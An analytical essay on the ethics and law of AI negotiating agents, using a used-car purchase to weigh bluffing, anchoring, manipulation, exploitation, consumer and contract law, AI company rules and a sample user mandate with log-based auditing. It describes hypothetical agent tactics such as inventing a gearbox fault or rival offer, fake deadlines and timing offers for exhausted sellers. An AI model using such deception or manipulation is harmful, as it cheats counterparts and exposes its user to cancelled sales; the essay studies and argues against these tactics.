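Albert Carr argued in 1968 that business has the ethics of a game. In passages collected in Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, Carr compared business to poker, where players hide their strength and may properly bluff even a friend. He wrote that people don't think worse of poker for this and shouldn't think worse of business either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) similarly allows that misdirection in games and sports may not be wrong at all.

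The comparison supports the low opening and a bluff such as "she can't go above $8,500". It does not support the invented gearbox fault, because poker players may bluff about their cards but may not mark them. Many negotiators seem to draw the same line. *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier* (Dees and Cramton, 1991) discusses widespread ambivalence about deceiving others over the price one would accept. According to Carson's *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993), Dees and Cramton gathered considerable evidence that people generally condone such deception but not deception about facts, such as the condition of the goods.

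Critics reply that the comparison with poker is weak. *Of Dice and Men* reports Norman Gillespie's objection that business is part of a wider ethical life, and that people should be able to shape the rules they live under. Poker players also choose to play, know the rules and can see who else is playing. Someone who lists a car for sale may not know that he has entered a contest, let alone one against a program that has analyzed data on thousands of sellers.

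Carr's defense that everyone knows the rules is also weak for the most profitable bluffs. When every seller expects buyers to understate their limits, doing so deceives almost nobody and earns almost nothing. So if the bluff earns a lot, some sellers evidently did not expect it, and the defense does not apply to them.

### When the other side does it too

Human negotiators bluff and use pressure, so an agent that refuses to do either may seem to be giving its user's money away. In Dees and Cramton's careful version of this argument, moral duties in business depend on trust that others will follow the same rules, and a duty weakens when there are no grounds for that trust.

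Carson applies a similar idea to a homeowner who calls $90,000 her lowest price when she would take $80,000. He argues that this is usually permissible if she has good reason to think the buyer is misstating his position too, and usually impermissible otherwise. The car buyer's agent has no such reason when it first contacts a stranger. Under Carson's argument, it may therefore answer a bluff with a bluff, but it may not bluff everyone by default. The agent can also stay honest by keeping the buyer's limit to itself, and Carson knows of no serious argument that doing so is wrong.

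A teaching outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, attributes to Carr the claim that people who avoid such practices put themselves at a serious disadvantage. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that how much the buyer would lose through restraint depends on the tactic. More ambitious openings had a correlation of 0.39 with an agent's payout. The correlation was only 0.08 for presenting a preference as a fixed limit, and close to zero for false urgency and false claims.

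These results are weak evidence about false urgency, which agents directed at the other side in only 0.9% of negotiations with a user. When a tactic is that rare, even an advantage of half a standard deviation would produce a correlation of about 0.05, so the study could have missed a smaller advantage. The counterparts were also LLMs, and people may react differently to a fake deadline. Still, the evidence suggests that the buyer would lose more from giving up ambitious openings than from giving up lies.

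Deception can cause sales that should not happen, which leaves the buyer and seller worse off in total. Some defenders would add that restraint by one side only moves money, but this is true only of the price in a deal that would happen anyway. If the car sells for $8,900 instead of $8,600 in such a deal, the seller gains exactly what the buyer loses. Now suppose a different buyer values the car at only $7,500. Her agent invents the gearbox fault, and the frightened seller accepts $7,200. She gains $300, but he loses $800 because the dealer would still have paid $8,000. Together they are $500 worse off than if he had sold to the dealer.

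### Going around someone's judgment

The most common objection to using biases is that it is manipulation, which influences people by bypassing their judgment. Philosophers define manipulation differently. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, meaning that the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, instead defines it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, as when a belief is false or someone fears something harmless. He has since extended the account to include pressure that makes people act against their better judgment, so that on his view all manipulation works by causing a mistake.

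The two accounts give different answers for the car:

| Use | Is the influence hidden? | Does it work through a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an offer to avoid a refusal | No, he sees a better offer | No |
| Opening low as an anchor | Partly, since he sees the number but may not notice its pull | Yes, if the agent wants him to misjudge the car's value |
| Writing when he is exhausted | Yes, unless he guesses why the offer came so late | Yes |
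| Waiting until the day before he moves | Yes, unless he guesses that the agent waited | No, because his hurry is a real reason to accept less |
| Inventing a rival car | Partly, since he feels the pressure but can't see that it is fake | Yes |
| Inventing a gearbox fault | Yes | Yes |

Noggle's account is more useful to a designer than one that defines manipulation as hidden influence. That definition leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are obvious to their target, and it covers a lot of innocent behavior, since the seller rarely knows why any offer arrives when it does. The test for a bias works here too. An exhausted seller might well not stand by his decision once he is rested and informed. A seller who has to leave on Sunday probably would, so if it is wrong to profit from his hurry, it must be for some reason other than manipulation.

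An agent may also learn to write late at night without anyone planning it. Some philosophers think manipulation requires an intention, in which case neither the agent nor its designer would be manipulating anyone. Michael Klenk argues that carelessness is enough, because manipulators disregard whether their way of influencing people gives them any real reason to do what the manipulators want. Klenk's view seems better for a company, because the company can find the pattern in its logs and stop it, and if it notices the pattern and lets it continue, it has decided to keep it.

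Many philosophers hold only that there is a presumption against manipulation, which other considerations can defeat or outweigh, so a manipulative tactic is not necessarily wrong. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because the word also covers everyday kindnesses such as putting a nervous guest at ease. But that kindness benefits the guest, whereas the timing only lowers the price the exhausted seller gets.

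### Is a low opening just hard bargaining?

A buyer who opens low to leave room for concessions may send exactly the same message as one who opens low to distort the seller's judgment. Somebody has to name a number first, and any number will anchor the other side to some extent, so objecting to the agent's choice may seem pointless.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defense of *nudges*, small changes in how people see their options that steer their choices, with an analogy. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival out of the door on purpose. Likewise, an agent that can't avoid anchoring the seller still chooses how strongly to anchor him.

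A designer can measure how much an agent's opening offer exploits a seller's ignorance by asking what the agent would offer a seller who had just looked up similar cars. Suppose its best opening offer to that seller is $8,200, and it opens at $7,800 only with sellers who haven't checked. The $8,200 offer is ordinary hard bargaining, since it works even on someone who knows what the car is worth, but the further $400 reduction exploits the seller's ignorance. An agent that opens at $8,200 with everyone keeps most of the benefit of an ambitious opening without depending on the seller's mistake.

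Even the $7,800 opening is much less serious than the false claims. It is a real offer that the seller could accept, and he can largely undo its effect by looking up prices or thinking about his own target, whereas he can't work out just by thinking that the rival car doesn't exist.

### Unfair deals that help both sides

The hurried seller's case raises a different objection. If the agent waits until Saturday and buys the car for $8,300, the seller may have a complaint about the price, even though nobody has deceived him, he agrees freely, and he gets $300 more than the dealer would pay.

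Philosophers usually call taking unfair advantage of someone *exploitation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that Alan Wertheimer argued a deal can be exploitative even if both sides gain from it and consent to it. He judged deals against the price in an imagined competitive market, where neither side is under undue pressure or knows more than the other. An equal split of the surplus would be a simpler standard, but it fails in an extreme case. If a hiker dying of thirst pays $1,000 for a bottle of water, he gets almost all of the surplus because his life is worth far more to him than $1,000, yet the seller is plainly the one taking advantage.

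For the car, Wertheimer's standard suggests a fair price of about $9,200, so an offer of $8,300 gives the seller $900 less than that. The standard may be too strict. Critics point out that people often spend more because they failed to plan, and that selling a sandwich to someone who forgot her lunch doesn't wrong her. A fairer standard might be the price several cash buyers would reach by bidding against each other for a car that must be sold by Sunday. If that price is $8,800, the agent can fairly offer it. An offer of $8,300 depends on the seller having no time to find those other buyers.

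John Locke made a similar distinction in the seventeenth century. He saw nothing unjust in charging the market price for corn in a town close to famine, but thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally costs £100. An agent that checks a seller's messages for signs of hurry is looking for someone in a position like the captain's.

Matt Zwolinski has defended deals like these, including the sale of generators at inflated prices after a disaster. He relies on the *non-worseness claim*, that making a deal can't be morally worse than not making it if the buyer was free to ignore the seller altogether, both agree to the deal and gain from it, and no one else is harmed. Nobody blames people who stay at home after a disaster instead of selling generators, so it seems odd to blame someone who sells them at a high price. But Zwolinski thinks it is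 wrong to demand everything a stranded person owns in return for a rescue.

Most philosophers who write on exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim. Even if it is true, it gives the agent little help. The buyer wants the car and would pay $8,800, so the agent is choosing between two deals, not between $8,300 and walking away. The claim also assumes real consent, so it doesn't cover the invented rival or the gearbox fault.

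Zwolinski's argument does give designers a reason not to build an agent that refuses to deal with anyone who seems desperate. Such an agent would leave the seller with the dealer's $8,000. It is better to limit how far the agent presses such people.

### One deal and a million

A human buyer who notices that late-night offers work might use the tactic once in five years, but an agent can use it on every seller it meets. The agent also doesn't get tired, whereas a human who stays up until midnight to bargain with a tired seller will be tired too.

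The number of deals doesn't change what happens in any one of them. If a late offer costs a seller $50, he loses $50 whether the agent has used the tactic once or a million times. A wrong tactic is therefore wrong from its first use, and repeating one that is harmless in a single deal does not obviously make it wrong.

But scale weakens several excuses for a doubtful tactic, including ignorance. Benjamin Ferguson argues that people count as exploiters only if they believe, or should have believed, that their gain wrongs the other side. In most deals, neither side knows who got too much. But a company that has bought 100,000 cars and can see that late offers save it $50 per car knows that it has taken $5 million from tired sellers.

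Another excuse for using a counterpart's biases is that bargaining is a fair contest. But it is fair only if the two sides are roughly equal in skill, or at least if each knows what the other can do. A company can test hundreds of messages on thousands of sellers and keep the one that works best, while each seller gets one attempt and learns nothing from the others.

Gains and losses are less likely to even out across a person's deals if most buyers use the same agent. Instead of selling a car badly one year and buying one well the next, someone who is easily anchored would lose in every deal for the same reason. An ambitious opening offer that is acceptable from one buyer may therefore be a bad policy for a company with a large share of the market, even though each seller's loss is small.

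### Positions in the middle

The strictest of the middle positions allows only honest persuasion. The agent may predict anything about the seller, but it may influence him only with offers and reasons that it could explain to him openly. It may tell him that similar cars sold for $9,200 and that this one needs tires, if both are true, but it may not wait until he is tired to make an offer. This rule is easy to state and forbids most objectionable tactics, but the agent still needs a separate rule for choosing its opening offer, such as making the same offer it would make to an informed seller.

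A second position allows the agent to use biases only against professionals. This fits Carr's argument best, since a car dealer knows about anchors and has chosen to bargain for a living. But the agent has to guess who is a professional, and the person answering for the dealership may be a trainee at the end of a long shift. Experience also doesn't reliably protect people, as shown by the professional analysts who followed a biased AI agent. The rule would be safer if it covered only opening offers and bluffs about limits, and if the agent treated anyone it was unsure about as a private seller.

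Another approach is to ask which rules people would accept before knowing whether they would be the buyer or the seller. Suppose extremely low openings shift $150 from sellers to buyers but also make 3% more negotiations fail. If each deal creates $2,000 of surplus, the added failures lose an average of $60 per negotiation. For someone equally likely to be on either side, the $150 cancels out and the expected loss is $30, half of the $60, so they would reject such openings. They would welcome forecasts that prevent refusals, because these lead to more deals. They would also reject invented faults, which cause bad sales and make every honest statement harder to believe.

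The people choosing the rules must also not know how tired, poor or gullible they will be. Brian Barry argued that bargainers would refuse any arbitrator who gave them less than they could get by bargaining directly. An arbitrator acceptable to both would therefore preserve any advantage one side already had, including one that came from the other's desperation. The weakness of the approach is that real buyers know their roles. Dees and Cramton would also point out that people are less obliged to follow a rule when they can't trust others to follow it. The approach may suit a marketplace, which can impose one rule on everyone, better than it suits a single agent.

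### Correcting the seller's mistakes

The position most generous to the seller requires the agent to help him see his errors. The obvious objection is that this betrays the buyer, who is the agent's user. According to *AI Agents and the Law*, loyalty includes giving the principal all the benefits of the agent's actions, and an agent that talks the price up gives its user's money to the seller.

The objection is much stronger for some errors than for others. If the seller types $980 when he means $9,800, he has not really offered the car at that price. The agent should ask whether he meant it, and the buyer loses only a bargain that the seller would almost certainly have tried to cancel. If the seller is worried about the gearbox because of something false the agent wrote, the agent has to correct it, since the buyer has no right to gain from a false statement made on her behalf.

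The difficult case is a mistake the seller made on his own. Suppose his car is a better-equipped version that sells for $700 more, and he hasn't noticed. He could find this out in five minutes, and buyers who know cars have always profited from such knowledge. The agent may reasonably stay silent unless the buyer has told it to speak up. But if the seller asks whether all versions sell for the same price, the agent must either answer truthfully or say that it won't advise him on the value.

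An agent already corrects some errors when this helps its user. If the seller overvalues his car at $11,000, for example, the agent will show him recent sales. That is honest as long as the agent doesn't pick only the cheapest sales or imply that it would also have corrected him if he had been asking too little.

A general instruction to be considerate to the seller would be risky, because the agent may then reveal the buyer's limit. In Li and Shi's tests of 13 models, neither special prompts nor extra training removed the tradeoff between leaking secrets and refusing the user's own reasonable requests. It is safer to give the agent narrow rules: question obvious slips, correct anything false it has said, and answer truthfully or not at all.

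## Setting the agent's limits: law, company rules and the user's mandate

If a buyer's agent lies about a car, the seller can often cancel the sale. But the law mostly leaves the agent free to start with a low offer or to message the seller when he is tired. AI companies ask more of their models, but their rules are too general to settle whether many tactics are allowed. The user can decide most of these cases in advance in a written mandate. If its clauses are specific enough, someone can check afterward whether the agent followed them.

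### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It applies even without deception, if the system distorts behavior and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

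The harm requirement excludes most haggling. A late-night offer that costs an exhausted seller $50 does him no significant harm, and the Act doesn't list exhaustion as a vulnerability. A seller who has fallen behind on his rent comes closer to counting as vulnerable, although the example in the Act's preamble is extreme poverty. The ban on manipulation also covers harm to a group, and it is not settled whether taking $50 from each of 100,000 sellers would count as significant harm.

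These rules matter much more to the company that supplies the agent than to the woman buying a car, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on other users.

### Consumer law depends on whom the agent serves

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a lower threshold. It forbids businesses to mislead or pressure consumers into decisions they would not otherwise have made, even if the harm is small. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time, so a dealership's agent that invents a deadline would break the rules. But the directive covers practices connected with selling to consumers. It doesn't cover a private buyer's agent that lies about having found another car, and it mostly excludes businesses that buy from consumers.

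Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, can protect sellers as well as buyers. In 2022, the home-buying company Opendoor agreed to pay $62 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of misleading homeowners about how much they would make by selling to it. A company running agents for thousands of car buyers could face a similar case, but a private person buying one car is an unlikely target.

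A practice that deceives nobody can still be *unfair* under US law if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Under FTC policy, a small harm to many people can count as substantial, so the late-night offers might meet that part of the test. The company would probably answer that a tired seller can avoid the loss by replying in the morning.

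Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) write in *Designing Loyalty* that the FTC's past actions against AI companies were mostly about exaggerated marketing, and that it is unclear how the FTC will treat agents. As of August, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on agents. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would forbid agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense. That would protect the car buyer from her own agent's provider, but it would not protect the seller.

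### Lies that undo a sale

Contract law protects private sellers better. In the United States, someone can usually cancel a contract if the other side's false statement led them to agree, they were justified in relying on it, and it was either fraudulent or material. A material false statement therefore counts even if nobody meant to deceive. If the LLM invents a gearbox fault and the seller lowers his price because of it, he may be able to take the car back, even if the buyer knew nothing about the false claim.

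The buyer can't easily blame the software because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues explain, the law treats it as an instrument of the person using it. In 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about claiming a reduced fare, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. It is less clear when a user who suffers because of her agent's false statement can recover the loss from the company that supplied the agent.

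False statements about rival offers can also get a negotiator sued. In 1952, the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had falsely claimed that someone else would pay $10,000 a year for the premises.

Nearly all US states have adopted a uniform law on electronic transactions that covers mistakes people make while dealing with someone else's automated agent. A person who makes such a mistake can often cancel the deal if the agent gave him no chance to correct it and he reports it promptly. A seller who types $980 instead of $9,800 could probably use this rule, so an agent that accepts the price without mentioning the error may gain nothing.

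The same law allows an automated agent to make a binding contract without any human reviewing it, but doesn't settle whether the user authorized that particular deal. In Project Deal, the marketplace experiment with employees' belongings, Anthropic turned a short interview with each person into the agent's instructions. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* raises the question of what happens when an agent exceeds such a general mandate, with the duplicate snowboard as a possible example.

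### Where a bluff becomes a lie

When American lawyers negotiate, Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules forbids them from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. According to the official comment, negotiators by convention don't ordinarily treat estimates of value, or statements about what settlement a party would accept, as statements of material fact.

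In 2006, the association's ethics committee gave the example of an employer's lawyer, who may not tell a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee when he knows it would cost $20. The table shows how the rule applies to a lawyer representing the car buyer, who would really pay $10,000 and is not considering any other car.

| False statement | Under Rule 4.1 |
|---|---|
| She won't pay more than $8,500 | Ordinarily allowed |
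| The car is worth only $8,500 to her | Ordinarily allowed |
| Her bank will lend her only $8,500 | Forbidden |
| She has found a similar car for $8,500 | Forbidden |

The rule doesn't bind software or private buyers, and its exception for bluffing relies on conventions that a person selling one car may not know. It works better as an outer limit, so that an agent never tells a lie the rule forbids lawyers to tell. The word "knowingly" is also hard to apply to an LLM. A designer can avoid having to decide what the model knew by requiring evidence for every factual claim it makes.

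### Saying that it is an AI

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The United States has no such general federal duty, and state laws vary. California's bot law, as enacted, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content and encourage a sale. Anyone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable under this rule.

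An agent that identifies itself in its first message satisfies both rules, but businesses may treat it worse. Kern (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* that a car dealership controls which prices it discloses and through which channels, so it could put a buyer's agent at a disadvantage by restricting its access. The agent can say that it is an AI without revealing the buyer's name or price limit.

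### What AI companies ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, distinguishes *principals*, on whose behalf Claude acts, from everyone else in a conversation. In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate" toward the other party but not represent that party's interests. It should be courteous to AI agents that are courteous in return, and may treat adversarial ones with suspicion. It should treat instructions in a counterpart's message as information, not commands. An agent that follows this guidance would not reveal its user's limit just because a message told it to.

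The constitution's rules on honesty go further than Rule 4.1. They forbid nearly all lies, as well as creating false impressions with selective but true statements, so Claude shouldn't claim that the buyer won't go above $8,500. They also forbid techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, which should rule out timing an offer for when the seller is exhausted.

The low opening offer is harder to judge because an offer of $7,800 states no fact, yet the agent may have chosen it to distort the seller's idea of what the car is worth. "Considerate" could mean only being polite, or it could mean telling him that he has overlooked his car's better equipment. Askell and colleagues mostly prefer judgment to fixed rules, which makes Claude's choice in such cases harder to predict. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes, and some of Anthropic's specialized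 models don't fully fit it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, listed preventing serious harm to "users or others" among its goals. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In the revised version, faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI, and models should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want.

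These values alone don't settle whether an agent may understate its user's limit, because the bluff would be faithful to the user but dishonest. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the revision, explains why the company gives instructions so much weight. If OpenAI trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality very broadly. If the user explicitly forbids bluffing, faithfulness and honesty no longer conflict.

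### Lawyers, brokers and certificates

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how they represent clients while respecting a fair outcome. According to Parekh's summary of the article, *'The Art of the AI Deal'* (2026), Anthropic was also exploring "negotiation norms" for agents that meet other agents with opposing goals.

*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Anthropic was considering a document, signed by the user, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares it to a power of attorney. Anthropic was also weighing how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. These were ideas under discussion, not a policy. The account relies on unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment.

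A signed document would be more useful if the other side could verify it. Agents now often use their user's login, so they look like the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose digital credentials that would identify the user, the company controlling the agent, and the scope of the agent's authority. For a car purchase, the credential should confirm that the agent may make binding offers, but it should not state the maximum price, because that would reveal the buyer's reservation price before the talks began.

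The Project Swap researchers, who studied book trading by AI agents at Anthropic, compare agents with brokers. Colliander reports their observation that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

The second test would be difficult to run for one person. Across 201 participants, Project Swap's agents matched their users' preferences on an average of 61% of pairs from a list of ten books. That average is clearly better than guessing, but about one in five random rankings would score at least 61%, so a single user's score is weak evidence of whether the agent understood her preferences. A certifier could therefore approve an agent's general ability and still leave each user to check her own instructions.

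The broker's duty is also easier to enforce than an agent's would be, because shares, unlike used cars, have a public market price. Both tests concern the client, so to protect counterparts a certifier would have to add cases such as a confused seller or an obvious typing error.

### A mandate for one car

The sample below is for the woman who would pay up to $10,000 for a car listed at $9,800, when similar cars sell for about $9,200.

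| Clause | Instruction | Can the logs show compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Buy this car for as little as the rules allow, by December 18. Give up the deal rather than break a rule. | The deadline, yes. The effort, no. |
| Reservation price | Pay no more than $10,000, including fees. Never reveal this figure. | Yes, apart from subtle hints |
| Permitted persuasion | Open at $8,200. Use only true statements about the car, recent sales and how soon the buyer can pay. | Yes, if they include the evidence |
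| Forbidden acts | Invent no facts, rival offers, deadlines or limits. Don't use tiredness, distress or confusion to choose an offer or its timing. Question any price that looks like a typing error. | False claims, mostly. Use of tiredness, only over many sales. |
| Disclosure | Say in the first message that an AI is writing for a private buyer. Correct any false statement before closing. | The first message, yes. Corrections, only for known errors. |
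| Consulting the user | Ask before offering or accepting more than $9,300, paying a deposit or skipping an inspection. Ask if the seller seems desperate or seriously confused. | The first three, yes. The last, partly. |
| Records | Keep every message and offer with its time, the evidence for each claim, the software version and the buyer's approvals. | Some gaps, by comparison with the seller's copy |

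Ordinary code should hold the $10,000 limit, where neither the seller nor the language model can see it. The agent opens at $8,200, the same offer it would make to a seller who had just looked up prices. The ban on invented limits is stricter than Rule 4.1. A buyer who wants to bluff could remove the ban, but the model might then refuse to follow her instructions.

Consulting her too often also has a cost. At $9,200, the car is worth $800 more to her than its price. If waiting for her reply carries a 5% risk of losing the deal, asking costs her $40 on average. That is reasonable if asking has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a mistake worth more than $400, but not for every small concession. With the $9,300 threshold, the agent therefore handles ordinary offers itself and asks her only once the price exceeds what similar cars sell for.

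The buyer's signature can't make a fraudulent statement lawful, and it shouldn't make her responsible for whatever the model invents. Her contract with the provider should specify who pays if the seller cancels because of a false claim that she neither made nor approved. It should also cover the records of the sale. Under the duty of loyalty that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose, the provider would need informed consent to use data from the sale for anything but carrying out the user's instructions. It would need that consent, for example, to fit the acceptance curves it uses for its next customers. The proposal protects the buyer but doesn't require the seller's consent, even though his replies would supply much of the data.

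### What the logs can show

Simple code can check the final price, the opening offer, the first message and the approvals, but factual claims take more work to check. If the agent writes that three similar cars sold for $9,200, the log should include the listings so a reviewer can verify the claim and see whether the agent left out more expensive ones. Claims from the user need evidence too, since she may have told the agent about a rival car that doesn't exist.

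An agent's motives are much harder to check. A message sent at 11 p.m. doesn't prove that the agent was waiting for the seller to tire, and an LLM's written reasoning may not include the real cause of its choice. Only a pattern over many sales would be convincing. If 20% of offers normally go out after 10 p.m., but 30% do when the seller has mentioned being tired, a provider would need about 290 negotiations of each kind to detect the difference reliably.

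A better-written clause can avoid most of this problem. Suppose the mandate requires the agent to reply within ten minutes, or at 10 a.m. the next day if a message arrives at night. A single late offer is then a visible violation, whatever caused the delay. Similarly, if the mandate fixes the opening offer at $8,200, nobody has to judge whether the agent was exploiting the seller's ignorance.

The instruction to buy the car for as little as possible cannot be rewritten this way, because the log contains the price the seller accepted but not the lowest price he would have accepted.
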